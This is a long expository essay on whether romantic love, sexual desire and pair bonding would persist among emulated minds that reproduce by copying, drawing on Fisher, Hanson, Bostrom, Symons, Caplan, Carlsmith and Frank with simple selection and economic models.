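# Romantic Love and Sexuality in Minds That Reproduce by Copying

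## Desire, romance, pair bonds and reproduction by copying

Romantic love and sexual desire evolved in a species where every child has two parents. A mind that ran on a computer could reproduce without a partner. Copying its file to a second machine would create a new mind with one predecessor and no childhood. Economists and philosophers have asked what would then become of love and sex. The question is partly a forecast of which traits would persist once reproduction no longer depended on them. It is also about whether a future full of thriving minds who never fall in love would lack something important, or whether love was only ever a means of getting children raised.

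The word "love" covers several things that need to be considered separately. Sexual desire is the motive to have sex, with one partner in particular or with anyone. Romantic love is intense attraction to and concern for a particular person, with a wish for closeness and usually a wish to be loved in return. A pair bond is a lasting, selective attachment between two partners. The three often occur together, but a mind that lacked one might still have the others.

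### Three systems

The best-known way of separating desire, romance and pair bonding comes from the anthropologist Helen Fisher. In *Lust, Attraction, and Attachment in Mammalian Reproduction* (1998), she proposed that mammals have three emotion systems for mating and reproduction. In *Defining the Brain Systems of Lust, Romantic Attraction, and Attachment* (2002), Fisher, Aron and colleagues proposed a distinct chemistry and function for each. Lust is a craving for sexual gratification, which they link mainly to estrogens and androgens. It evolved to get an animal to mate with any suitable partner. Attraction focuses energy and attention on one preferred partner, and it evolved to save time and effort in choosing a mate. In humans it brings exhilaration, intrusive thoughts about the beloved and a craving for emotional union. Attachment involves closeness, shared chores and anxiety at separation,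 along with feelings of calm and security in humans. They link it to oxytocin and vasopressin, and suppose that it evolved to keep two parents together until they had finished raising their young.

Sexual desire, romantic love and attachment can occur separately. Middle-aged men and women who took testosterone had more sexual thoughts and more sex, but did not report more romantic passion for their partners or deeper attachment to them. People fall in love with someone they have never touched, or stay devoted to a spouse they no longer desire. In about 90% of some 180 songbird species that live in pairs, individuals also mate outside the pair. So a mind could in principle lose one of these motives and keep the others, and a prediction about sexual desire need not hold for attachment.

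The chemistry is the weaker part of the theory. Fisher and colleagues inferred which neurotransmitters were involved by comparing thirteen features of infatuation from the psychological literature with the known effects of dopamine, norepinephrine and serotonin, while their own brain scans were still under way. Bode (2023), in *Romantic love evolved by co-opting mother-infant bonding*, considers the theory outdated. He argues that human romantic love co-opted mechanisms that already bound mothers to infants, citing brain-imaging studies that found overlapping activity in romantic and maternal love. He also splits Fisher's attraction in two: courtship attraction, which picks out a mate (as in a crush), and bonding attraction, which forms around someone to whom one is already becoming attached. Bode calls his case preliminary. But he keeps the idea of distinct systems that interact, which matters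 most for asking which of them might survive.

Witczak, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *The expression of father-daughter bond behaviors influences adult partner attachment*, list the usual signs of a pair bond: partners prefer to be near each other, drive off intruders together, suffer when apart and calm each other under stress. They note that mating supports such a bond, but two animals can form one without it. *What makes a pair bond in a Neotropical primate* (2020) distinguishes "pair living" from "pair bonding", because animals can share a territory without being bonded. The bond can also take months to form. Witczak and colleagues tested young female titi monkeys, a species that forms long-term pairs, and found that a week after pairing they still spent more time near their fathers than near their new mates. They showed a slight preference for their mates only at six months.

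### Why humans form pairs

The usual explanation for human pair bonds is that children take a lot of time and effort to raise. Wong sets out Fisher's version in *Love*, a short 2009 article for *Scientific American*. Once human ancestors walked upright, mothers had to carry infants in their arms, so they needed a partner to help feed and protect the family. Early bonds probably lasted a few years, until the child was weaned and walking. Brains later grew larger, but a pelvis built for walking limits the size of a newborn's head, so human babies are born at an earlier stage of development than other primates and have a long childhood. Parents who stayed together longer would have had an advantage in rearing them.

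Nitschke, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Human Pair Bonds*, call cooperative parenting the "predominant theory" but argue instead for mate guarding, in which a man stays with his partner to keep rivals away. Women stop being fertile at around 45, while men can go on fathering children, so as lifespans lengthened there were more fertile men for each fertile woman. A man who left his partner to look for another faced many rivals, so he did better by staying and guarding her.

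To test the idea, Nitschke and colleagues wrote a system of 17 differential equations that track males and females as they mate, pair up, care for young, age and die. Males either guard one mate or mate with many, and sons inherit their father's strategy. Only the multiple maters survive when expected adult lifespan is 22 years, roughly a chimpanzee's, and only the guarders survive when it is 38 years, a figure for human hunter-gatherers. When they let female fertility continue for life, multiple mating prevailed in every case they examined. The number of unpaired males for each female free to conceive best predicts the switch to guarding. In one case with values between those of chimpanzees and humans, guarding took over at a ratio of about nine to one.

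The model leaves out female choice and the population's age structure, and guarding keeps its advantage only if rivals rarely father a guarded mate's offspring and pairs rarely break up. It shows only that guarding could have produced pair bonds. This dispute matters less for copied minds, because helping to raise a child and guarding a fertile mate are roles that exist only when reproduction takes two, and copying removes both.

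### Motives outlive their functions

Love need not disappear when it loses its evolutionary function. A trait's function is the effect that led selection to preserve it, while a motive is what the creature wants, and the two can differ completely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, explains why in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). An animal can't work out that eating fat in autumn will help it to have offspring in summer. But a brain that enjoys fat could evolve, because the enjoyment is immediate and, in the ancestral environment, went along with reproductive success. Sex worked the same way. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already enjoyed.

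Contraception shows that people can desire sex without wanting to reproduce. A creature that wanted only to spread its genes would have no interest in sex with a condom. Humans enjoy sex whether or not it can lead to pregnancy, and many use contraception even though they know that sex evolved for reproduction.

Reliable contraception has existed for only a few generations, so it shows that a motive can persist without its function within a lifetime, but gives little evidence of what would happen over a million years. Yudkowsky allows that selection, given long enough, might produce creatures that care only about reproduction. Biologists use the term relaxed selection when a trait no longer affects reproductive success, so selection no longer maintains it. Human desire has not reached that point because wanting sex still has some effect on who has children, but it might have no effect on which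 minds reproduce by copying.

### How a mind would copy itself

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed picture of such minds. Economist Robin Hanson's "ems" are emulations, minds made by scanning a human brain in detail and running the model on a computer. The technology is hypothetical, but Hanson assumes it will work and become cheap, perhaps within a century, and uses standard social science to guess what would follow.

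First, a scan records the brain's cells and their connections. Engineers then build a model in which the same signals pass along the same connections, and run it on fast hardware. If the model is good enough, the emulation thinks and behaves like the person whose brain was scanned. To reproduce it, someone loads its current state into a blank machine. The two minds start with identical memories and habits, and their experiences then diverge. An employer could train one emulation for a job and then make a million copies of it.

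Copying duplicates one mind, whereas having a child combines the genes of two people and produces someone unlike either. Courtship no longer affects who reproduces, because whoever controls the hardware decides, and in Hanson's scenario that is usually someone with a job to fill. The copy is an adult from its first moment, so there is no pregnancy and no infant to feed. (Hanson expects some child emulations, but so few that they would often be celebrities.) A copy also inherits skills, grudges and present attachments, which a child does not, so copying an emulation in love would produce another emulation in love with the same person.

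An emulation has human desires because the scanned person had them, and love carried over in this way is retained love. Hanson thinks that engineers would understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of useful changes, so much of human nature would remain whether or not anybody wanted it. He forecasts that demand for sex and romance would probably persist. A mind designed from scratch has no ancestors who courted or raised young. Its motives come from its designers or its training, so there is no reason to expect love unless one of these produced it. Engineered love is love, desire or a loving partner that someone deliberately creates or alters. The border between the two kinds is blurry, since an engineer might make a scanned mind less capable of jealousy or more devoted.

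### Selection without sex

Selection would continue among minds that reproduce by copying, even without mating. Selection is change in a population because some heritable types leave more copies than others, and it needs only variation, inheritance and unequal copying. Even with exact copying, there would be variation because different people would supply the original scans, copies would have different experiences, and engineers would make edits. Inheritance would be close to perfect. Hanson expects copying to be extremely unequal, with most wages going to the copies of the thousand most productive originals. He says strong worldwide regulation could prevent this competition, though it would take a lot of surveillance.

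A small difference in copying rates can quickly change a population. Suppose half of a population can fall in love and half cannot, and that in each round of copying the half that cannot leaves 1% more copies. After *n* rounds, the ratio of minds that cannot fall in love to minds that can is 1.01 to the power *n*. Minds that cannot fall in love make up about 73% of the population after 100 rounds and more than 99% after 500. These rounds could pass much faster than human generations, which take decades, because copying a mind might take only as long as moving a file.

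The outcome depends on whether that 1% is an advantage or a disadvantage. If people in love make worse workers, love becomes rarer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described futures in which competition has a similar effect. If love makes workers steadier or teams better, it spreads by the same arithmetic. If it makes no difference, selection neither favors nor removes it. In animals, mutations can slowly erode a trait that selection no longer maintains, but computers can copy files almost without error, so a human capacity for love might persist indefinitely.

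### What love is worth

None of this settles whether the loss of love would matter. A thing has final value (much of the literature says "intrinsic value") if it is worth having for its own sake, even when nothing further comes of it.

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. Money is the standard example. Love has some instrumental value for humans. Witczak and colleagues cite research that links supportive relationships to healthier habits, better resistance to stress and possibly longer life. A thing can have both instrumental and intrinsic value, so evidence that love is useful doesn't rule out that it is also valuable in itself.

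How love evolved doesn't settle what it is worth. Even if it evolved because it got children raised or kept rivals away, what it did for human ancestors doesn't show that it is good for nothing else. Yudkowsky traces human tastes to natural selection and sees no reason to disown them. That people want love for its own sake doesn't settle the question either, because creatures with their evolutionary history would want it whether or not it was worth wanting.

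This is why the discussion turns to idealized reflection, the judgment people would reach if they were fully informed, reasoned well and had time to think. Someone who swears off love the week after a divorce may be right, but few people would treat that decision as final. Nearly everyone who judges a loveless future today belongs to a species that falls in love and has no experience of the alternative. Philosophers disagree about how the idealizing should work and whether different people who went through it would agree.

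There are three separate questions: whether love and sexuality would last among minds that reproduce by copying, whether people reflecting under ideal conditions would value them for their own sake or only as means, and whether engineered or retained forms would be enough. A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the others. Love might last only because nobody edited it out, or it might disappear even though everyone, on reflection, would have wanted to keep it. A partner designed to be unable to leave might be counted as evidence that love had survived, yet not be what anyone had hoped to preserve.

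## The case that competition would remove love and sex

Love could disappear from a population of copied minds without anyone deciding to get rid of it. Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that competition might be enough. He describes two futures in which minds become more capable while most of what people care about vanishes. He thinks nobody has strong grounds for confidence that evolution will keep producing more complex and admirable creatures just because it has so far, or that it will do the reverse.

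Bostrom describes a future he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", whose inhabitants may be conscious but rarely or never do anything for pleasure. He lists fourteen things that people enjoy for their own sake, including love, sex, friendship, parenting, dancing and sport. Tastes that helped human ancestors reproduce might not help their successors. If the best way to reproduce in the future is "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", minds that would rather do something else will leave fewer copies.

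In the other future, emulations rent specialized modules to do their arithmetic, conversation and eventually decisions about their personal lives. More efficient minds would outcompete any that insisted on doing all this themselves. There might be no conscious minds left at the end, in which case the loss of love would be a small part of a larger loss. All-Work-And-No-Fun is the better test of whether competition would remove love, since the minds in it could still feel love if competition allowed it.

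### From plenty to subsistence

People in rich countries can spend time and resources on love partly because they don't try to have as many children as possible. As Bostrom points out, a man who wanted that would donate to sperm banks as often as they let him, and hardly anyone does. Biology also limits population growth, since a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes about fifteen years to grow up. With both limits in place, economies have long grown faster than populations, so average incomes have risen.

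Copying removes the biological limit on how fast a population can grow. A new copy can be copied again at once, so Bostrom thinks a population of emulations could double in days or less. No economy could keep up, because even if settlers spread through space in all directions at the speed of light, their resources would grow only polynomially (as a fixed power of the time elapsed), and exponential growth eventually overtakes any polynomial. Unless someone limited copying, average income would fall until minds earned barely enough to keep running. A welfare program that guaranteed an income to every copy would soon go bankrupt.

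At that point, a mind that spends an evening with a lover still has to pay for its hardware but earns nothing, while a rival who works through the evening can afford another copy sooner.

### What romance would cost

One way lovers could fall behind in copying is by spending time on romance. Suppose that lovers give a share *c* of their productive time to romance, that their rivals give none, and that each group grows at a rate proportional to the time it spends working. Lovers then grow at (1 − *c*) times their rivals' rate. While the rivals double *n* times, and so multiply by 2^*n*, the lovers multiply by only 2^((1 − *c*)*n*). The ratio of lovers to rivals therefore falls by a factor of 2^(*cn*).

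Let *c* be 5%, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour working day. If the groups start out equal in size, the rivals outnumber the lovers 32 to 1 after 100 doublings and 1,024 to 1 after 200. At one doubling a day, the first 100 would take a little over three months.

The 100 doublings could not really happen that fast, because they would multiply the rivals by more than 10^30. Hardware would run out long before, and from then on new copies could only replace old ones. The formula for the ratio still works if lovers and rivals lose copies at the same rate, with *n* now counting the doublings that the rivals would have managed without those losses. But the lovers, who also multiply while there is room to expand, just more slowly, shrink in number once the supply of hardware is fixed.

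Bostrom draws a similar distinction between two senses of being outcompeted. He calls minds that have kept consciousness and an interest in things like love "eudaemonic agents". These agents might die out as rivals take over their resources, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of all minds and wealth shrinks towards zero. Bostrom doubts that they could protect their property forever. The second outcome could satisfy someone who only wanted love to go on existing somewhere, but he considers even that outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

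All this assumes that romance does not improve a person's work. If a bond instead raises a lover's output per hour by a fraction *b*, lovers grow at (1 − *c*)(1 + *b*) times their rivals' rate and outgrow them whenever *b* is greater than *c*/(1 − *c*). With *c* at 5%, the two groups grow equally fast when *b* is about 5.3%. The table continues the illustration, again starting with equal numbers of lovers and rivals.

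| Gain in hourly output from the bond | After 100 doublings | After 200 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rivals lead 32 to 1 | Rivals lead 1,024 to 1 |
| 5% | Rivals lead 1.2 to 1 | Rivals lead 1.4 to 1 |
| 10% | Lovers lead 23 to 1 | Lovers lead 512 to 1 |

The argument that competition would remove love works only if love would be a net disadvantage, and Bostrom offers no evidence that it would be. He only asks what grounds anyone has for confidence that its benefits would continue to outweigh its drawbacks. That is a fair question for an optimist, but it leaves open whether love would rank high or low in competitive value. Hanson, who also expects fierce competition among emulations, thinks romance would survive it.

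### Courtship as advertising

One might hope that love and its trappings would survive as a kind of advertising. One evolutionary explanation for why people write poems, dance and give expensive presents is that such displays are hard to fake. A peacock in poor condition can't grow a magnificent tail, so peahens that prefer magnificent tails get healthy mates. If minds in a competitive future still had to prove their quality to one another, they might keep some wasteful and delightful habits to do it.

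Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, many displays in nature exist because animals choose mates, and emulations would reproduce without mates. Second, there might be better ways to prove one's quality. A bank already prefers to see an applicant's financial statements rather than a Rolex, and in future an auditing firm might inspect a mind directly and certify its quality. The certificate would be as hard to fake as a peacock's tail, and an honest mind would need far fewer resources to provide it. Third, some displays aren't worth having. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed by destroying their own wealth in public, and future displays might include a lot of such destruction and little poetry.

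The end of mate choice would affect love and sex more than humor or sport, because they are more closely tied to it. The auditing argument may not require auditors to understand emulated brains. If Hanson is right that engineers would understand these brains poorly, an inspector might find the file of a devoted partner as hard to interpret as a brain scan is now. But the inspector might still be able to test the partner's loyalty by loading a spare copy, offering it a bribe and seeing what it did.

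Even perfect auditing would make love useless only as proof of something else. Someone who no longer needs to impress anybody may still want company, and competition would remove that desire only if having it led to fewer copies.

### A couple with nothing to fear

A thought experiment by the anthropologist Donald Symons suggests that love might be useless even between partners who stay together for good. The psychologist Steven Pinker describes it in *Sage of Sex and Psyche* (Pinker, 2025), an obituary of Symons. In a draft of his book *The Blank Slate*, Pinker had suggested that romantic love was an adaptation to the interests a couple share through their children. In the extreme case, a couple on a desert island would be perfectly faithful, ignore pressure from relatives and die at the same moment, so whatever was good for one would be good for the other. Symons replied that this couple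 would not fall in love at all. They would have no other partners to choose from, so falling in love would be a waste. If their ancestors had been capable of it, selection would remove the feelings because they would be "all cost and no benefit", just as it removes the eyes of cave fish.

*The Many Roots of Our Suffering*, the chapter of *The Blank Slate* (2002) in which Pinker printed the reply, compares the couple to cells in one body. Heart cells and lung cells have identical genetic interests and cooperate perfectly without affection. The couple would have sex only to conceive, and sex would feel no better than releasing a hormone. This rests on a general theory that feelings evolved to deal with things that are hard to get or easy to lose. For example, people savor food, which was scarce for most of human history, but feel nothing in particular about oxygen.

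Copying could produce couples rather like this. An employer might find that two emulations work well as a team, and from then on always copy and shut down the two together. Neither could then leave more copies than the other. If Symons is right, teams that had lost their longing and jealousy would do better than teams that spent time on them.

Symons's couple can't be split up whatever they feel, so how well the comparison fits depends on why the employer keeps the two together. If a contract requires it, love adds nothing to the arrangement, as on the island. If the employer copies them as a pair because they are in love and work badly apart, they might be split up if they fell out of love.

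Emulations would also lack the mutations that gradually degraded the eyes of cave fish, so a team would keep its ordinary human feelings until someone edited them or a team with weaker feelings took its work.

Some of what people call love would still be useful to such a pair. Symons allows that you might feel pain on seeing your mate cut herself. Cells can coordinate through chemistry, but two separate minds have to notice what the other needs and be motivated to help. Some form of concern could therefore remain useful after infatuation had gone. Symons goes much further, claiming that without the possibility of suffering there would be no consciousness at all. That would follow only if consciousness evolved solely to cope with uncertainty and the couple faced none, but two emulations with a difficult job would face a lot of uncertainty.

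### Whether competition also produces love

The most direct recent criticism of this line of thought is that competition produced love. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made it in a talk about a future with many competing AI systems (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, 2025), and it applies to emulations as well. He points out that human ancestors, like other animals, lived under harsh competition, and that many of them evolved affection, friendship and love as a result. An animal with friends who help it in trouble does better than one without. Because cooperation is a strong way to compete, he sees no reason to assume that more competition would remove it.

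Millidge also disputes that competition makes everyone alike. Plankton compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet they remain diverse. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which other species gain by specializing against a type that has become common. A minority of minds that feel romantic love could persist in the same way if being rare gave them some advantage, though he does not suggest what it might be.

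Millidge thinks cooperative values evolve where many agents have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and gain by trading. Agents must also be able to betray one another but unable to calculate exactly when doing so would benefit them, so that they fall back on rules such as "don't steal". He concedes that AI systems might fail to meet several of these conditions. If they could read one another's minds, they would hardly have to worry about betrayal, and many human values would then disappear, "although maybe this is good". They might even merge instead of cooperating.

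This concession brings him close to Symons, whose couple had no use for love because neither could leave, and to Bostrom's auditors. Love is more likely to survive competition where partners have something to gain from each other but can't be sure of getting it. If inspection or a contract removes that doubt, one of the main reasons competition would favor love disappears.

A commenter on Millidge's talk raised a different difficulty, that competition among clever minds might produce many alliances but no friendship. A friend cares about the other for the other's own sake, while someone who helps an ally only for personal benefit will drop the ally when the benefit ends. Millidge largely agreed. He answered that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but that the resulting cooperation need not match the values people think of as good.

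The objection is weaker for emulations than for minds built from scratch. An emulation would already be able to care about someone for their own sake, so the only question is whether doing so would put it at a competitive disadvantage. Millidge's argument gives much less reason to expect sexual desire to survive, because allies can trust each other without having sex.

### Where loveless minds would come from

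Exact copying creates no new variation, so if the first minds were all devoted romantics, it might seem that all later minds would be too.

The first of Bostrom's two answers is that some people alive now would happily become emulations, make many copies of themselves and give up their leisure to do it, and their copies would come to dominate. This seems hard to deny, since people already differ in how much they care about romance. But selection among existing people could at most fill the world with copies of the least romantic productive person anyone had scanned, and that person might still fall in love occasionally.

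Bostrom also answers that minds change after copying, as they learn, mature or add new abilities, and that their later copies inherit the changes. If one worker out of a million lost interest in romance after a bad divorce and became exceptionally good at spreadsheet work, an employer could make the next million copies from that worker. Preventing this would mean forbidding people to experiment or change, and he thinks such a static society would be undesirable in itself.

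The same process can also favor love. An employer who found that a worker did better after falling in love could save the worker's state at that point and make copies from it. Learned variation speeds up selection but doesn't determine which traits are selected.

### Working now and loving later

Lovers might avoid this disadvantage by waiting. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, discusses the strategy-stealing assumption, which he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values are at no inherent disadvantage, because they can gather resources exactly as their rivals do and differ only in what they finally use them for. A mind that valued love could work as hard as one that didn't and postpone romance until the competition ended. In the illustration above, *c* would be zero until then.

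Love would then remain an aim but be absent from life, possibly for a very long time. Bostrom mentions agents who stay competitive only by permanently suppressing such inclinations, and it is hard to say that love survives in them.

A mind could also have others work for it. Carlsmith separates the labor in an economy from the values that direct it, and describes a future in which people own highly competitive AI workers and spend the proceeds as they like. A couple with such workers could spend all day together. But they would still be spending on themselves what a rival would reinvest, so the same arithmetic would apply, with *c* as a share of income instead of time.

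Carlsmith's main contribution is to separate two problems that writers on competition tend to treat as one. In the first, everyone would be better off slowing down. If all emulations want their evenings free, for example, they can agree to limit working hours, provided they can enforce the limit. In the second, some minds want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Carlsmith calls them "locusts", a word he came to regret. They don't want evenings off, so they have no reason to sign the agreement. Better technology might solve the coordination problem among reluctant workers, but lovers facing locusts would have to fight them, restrain them or stop anyone from creating them.

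Minds that love would lose less to competitors if they could defend what they already had. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and so estimated that leaving locusts alone would reduce the future's value by about a fifth. Others disputed the premise about defenders, and nobody has evidence about war between galaxies.

Carlsmith also asks whether things like love and joy might be so closely tied to power that even locusts would have them. He thinks competition may favor cooperation a little, but notes that people aren't nice to the weak. When someone in the audience suggested a world without love might contain other valuable things, he replied that a specific good is unlikely to turn up by accident.

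### Changing what pays

If competition would remove love under the existing rules, the remaining option is to change the rules. Bostrom proposes subsidizing eudaemonic minds and arrangements and taxing the kinds that crowd them out, so that a mind with time for love could again leave as many copies as a mind without it. He doesn't trust a free market to do this. Millions of people might want lovers to exist in the distant future, but each could see that their own contribution would make no difference, and keep the money.

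A cap on copying would keep incomes above subsistence. It would do less to protect lovers if the permits went to the highest bidder.

Bostrom thinks one country could not act alone either, because states that taxed drudgery would fall behind states that didn't. They might foresee this and abandon the policy in advance. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could sustain such a policy. It could be a world government, a stable alliance, or a moral code that everyone enforced. He acknowledges that such an order could become oppressive and permanent, and Carlsmith adds that it could stagnate.

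Selection also acts on the minds that maintain a subsidy for love. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model in which human behavior helps keep AI systems beneficial to people, and finds that selection may eliminate that behavior. The subsidy could fail in the same way if the minds that voted for it left fewer copies than the minds that resented paying for it.

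## The case that copied humans would keep love and sex

In the mating chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects love to survive the competition that worries Bostrom. The chapter covers sexuality, pair bonds, gender, unequal numbers of men and women, and a kind of partner he calls an "open source lover".

### A weaker desire

Hanson thinks emulations might try "tweaks" (small changes to the running model) with effects like those of castration, because sex takes time and attention and they wouldn't need it to reproduce. An emulation with a switch for desire might choose to turn it off for a busy month and on again for a holiday. Hanson adds that castrated men have tended to be less aggressive and obsessive, more sympathetic, and better at doing several things at once. An employer might value these traits as much as the time saved.

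Tweaks of this kind might still leave a lot of demand for partners, since eunuchs often wanted to marry and had active sex lives. Hanson considers two ways this demand could mostly disappear. Engineers might find tweaks that greatly weakened the desire for sex and romance without reducing productivity, and many of the best workers might accept them. Or cheap, vivid simulations might satisfy the urge so well that few emulations wanted a real partner. He thinks neither is likely, "at least for the early em era", because pair bonding and sexual behavior are so deeply rooted in human nature.

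Hanson expects emulations to keep nearly all large human capacities but to have weaker inclinations towards things such as art, sex and parenting. He expects the most entrenched features to last longest, including those that support social life and those that humans share with most mammals. Sexual desire is clearly one of these. Lasting pair bonds are uncommon among mammals, but if Bode is right that romantic love co-opted the bond between mother and infant, removing romantic love would mean interfering with that much older and more widespread bond.

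Another reason Hanson sets suppression aside is that its consequences are harder to work out. He assumes that emulations have "modestly strong desires for sex and related pair bonding", even if these are much weaker than human desires now. He also assumes that most emulations are clearly male or female, mostly prefer partners of the other sex, and stay together for about as long as human couples have. It is reasonable to start a forecast from an assumption made partly for convenience, but because he assumes pair bonding, the details he derives about couples are not evidence that emulations would form couples.

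If copied humans kept love, it might be calmer than the human average. Hanson expects most emulations to be near their most productive age, often 50 or more subjective years. He expects older minds to prefer peace to excitement and to have stronger attachments. In Fisher's terms, attachment would persist more than lust or attraction.

### Open source lovers

Most emulations would guard their files closely, because a thief could torture or enslave a stolen copy, but Hanson expects that some would let anyone copy and run them, like open source software. An open source lover is an emulation that anyone may run as a romantic or sexual partner. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason magazine's review of Hanson's book, describes such lovers as specialists with extraordinary erotic skills.

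Hanson thinks open source lovers would set a minimum quality for relationships, since nobody would have to settle for a partner much worse than the best one available. Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, quotes Hanson's estimate that the value per minute of an equal relationship "should not fall much below half" of the value per minute with the best open source lover.

The cost of hardware would explain the factor of one half. An open source lover is free to copy, but someone who spends an hour with one has to pay to run two minds. In an equal relationship, each partner pays to run only their own. Suppose an hour is worth *V* with the lover and *v* with the partner. For the same spending on hardware, the lover provides *V*/2 and the partner *v*, so the lover is the better buy only if *v* is less than *V*/2. People who earn barely enough to keep running would therefore have a good reason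 to stay with an ordinary partner who pays their own way.

Simulated partners would change this calculation if they cost much less to run than a whole mind. Hanson thinks intelligent characters in virtual reality would usually be too expensive, but he assumes that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. Conversational AI has improved so much since 2016 that this assumption now looks doubtful, which makes his scenario of cheap simulated romance more plausible than he thought.

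Open source lovers would also restore a link between being attractive and reproducing, because a mind that many people wanted as a partner would be copied often, much as peahens' choices favor peacocks with magnificent tails. This would select for minds that attract love, but it would select for minds that feel love only if customers could tell a devoted partner from a good actor and cared about the difference.

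### Couples at different speeds

An emulation's speed depends on its hardware, and running twice as fast costs about twice as much. A typical emulation in Hanson's scenario experiences a thousand days for each day on the calendar. Large differences in speed would probably make romance harder, because the partners could hardly hold a conversation. But employers might want more work from one sex than from the other, and Hanson expects couples to use differences in speed to solve that problem.

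If firms wanted 120 hours of women's work for every 100 hours of men's, the numbers of men and women could still be equal. Each woman could run 20% faster than her husband while she worked, doing twelve years of work in the time he did ten. They could run at the same speed in the evenings, since emulations can change speed by changing hardware.

Couples could also make different numbers of "spurs", Hanson's word for copies made at the start of a working day that end or retire by the close of the day. If a wife made six spurs for every five of her husband's, the firm would get its extra hours and the couple would still have one husband and one wife at home. Hanson offers these remedies only for modest imbalances. He expects spurs to do most of the work, and these copies would remember a husband or wife but would not go home to them.

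Emulations might find partners more easily than humans do. Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a "clan". Before asking someone out, an emulation could look up how earlier copies from its own clan had got on with members of that person's clan. He expects social circles to include only one member of each clan, to avoid complications. Partners would also look spectacular, since their appearance in virtual reality would be designed.

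### Who employers would copy

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, objects that this describes the wrong people. Hanson argues that emulations will typically do what humans typically do, but he also says that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. Elsewhere, he concludes that talking about emulations' love lives is "silly".

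Caplan (2016) later gave his reasons in more detail. Most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Their creators would choose which brains to copy and could treat the copies as slaves. Apart from law and morals, he thinks the only reason not to do so is that owners don't know what their workers are capable of, and copying would solve this problem. An owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and then threaten all later copies with horrible pain unless they did as well. Caplan expects most emulations to be effectively slaves "with little human personality", bred for docility like farm animals. (He doubts that they would be conscious, so he considers this a good outcome.)

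In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that humans have already varied a lot in how long they work and how much they submit to a boss. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. They also courted and married, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. Hanson adds that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labor, while employers who want creativity or initiative usually rely on other motives.

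In a second reply, *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says that the most productive people alive are the best evidence about emulations, and that the ones he knows are not remotely robot-like. He had used dozens of articles on what correlates with productivity, and none suggested that robot-like workers or tortured slaves did best in modern jobs. He asked Caplan for examples or citations. Hanson writes in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan offered nothing specific and referred him to the economics of slavery. Caplan did have one example of forced labor in advanced work, Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to build a bomb. Hanson also thinks slavery would bring owners little extra profit when free emulations already work for near-subsistence wages.

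Hanson's argument about slavery is stronger than Caplan's, but even if Caplan were right, love would not necessarily disappear, because a docile person can still be interested in other people. Enslaved people in the American South married even though the law did not recognize their marriages, and slaveholders knew that someone with a family was less likely to run away.

Caplan's point about selection is stronger, because extreme selection can turn a small average difference into a large one. Suppose 1% of eight billion people have no interest in romance, and employers copy the 1,000 most productive people in the world. If interest in romance is unrelated to productivity, about 10 of the 1,000 will lack it. Now suppose productivity follows a bell curve and people without the interest are on average half a standard deviation more productive (equivalent to 7.5 IQ points). They would then fill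 about 110 of the 1,000 places, or about 600 if the gap were a full standard deviation. If romantic people had the advantage instead, hardly anyone without the interest would be copied.

The best evidence about the direction of the gap slightly favors Hanson. He reports that more productive people tend to be married, and expects emulations to be married for that reason. The correlation may exist because hard workers are more attractive as partners, or because a spouse does the housework. Either way, an employer who picks the best workers to scan gets people capable of attachment.

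Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so unless someone kills people for their scans, the first emulations will be volunteers who expect decent treatment. They could insist on having a spouse scanned too, but people with nobody to leave behind might be the most willing to volunteer.

### Love as a commitment

Productive people tend to marry, but this doesn't explain why love would help anyone who wasn't raising children. The economist Robert Frank suggested a reason in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Suppose two people would both gain from moving to a new city together, but one of them has to give up a good job to go. Each will probably later meet someone more attractive or richer. A partner who stays only while staying is the best option will then leave, and if both can foresee this, neither will risk the move. Landlords and tenants deal with a similar problem by signing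 a lease, but Frank thinks love works better between partners, because someone who didn't choose you by calculation is less likely to leave you for a better offer.

The commitment also has to be visible. Frank argues that feelings show in people's faces, voices and behavior in ways that are hard to fake, so the easiest way to seem devoted and win others' trust is to actually feel that way.

Frank has a simple model of how honest people and cheats could coexist. Two honest partners in a joint venture earn 4 each, and two cheats earn 2 each. A cheat paired with an honest partner earns 6, and the partner earns nothing. Honest people can pay 1 to find out who else is honest. Those who pay can pair up with one another and net 3. Those who pick a partner at random can expect 4*h*, where *h* is the share of honest people. Paying is worthwhile only when *h* is below 75%. In that case the cheats are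 left with one another and earn 2, so honesty spreads. Above 75% nobody checks, cheats do better and honesty declines, so the population settles at 75% honest.

### If minds can be inspected

Frank's model suggests that minds able to inspect one another, as Bostrom and Millidge imagine, would still need love as a commitment. If inspecting a partner lowers the payoff by *k* instead of 1, the honest share settles at 1 − *k*/4 (as long as *k* is less than 2). With *k* at 0.04, 99% of the population is honest. People who can be inspected don't need to prove their devotion with poems and presents, but an inspector can only confirm devotion that they actually have.

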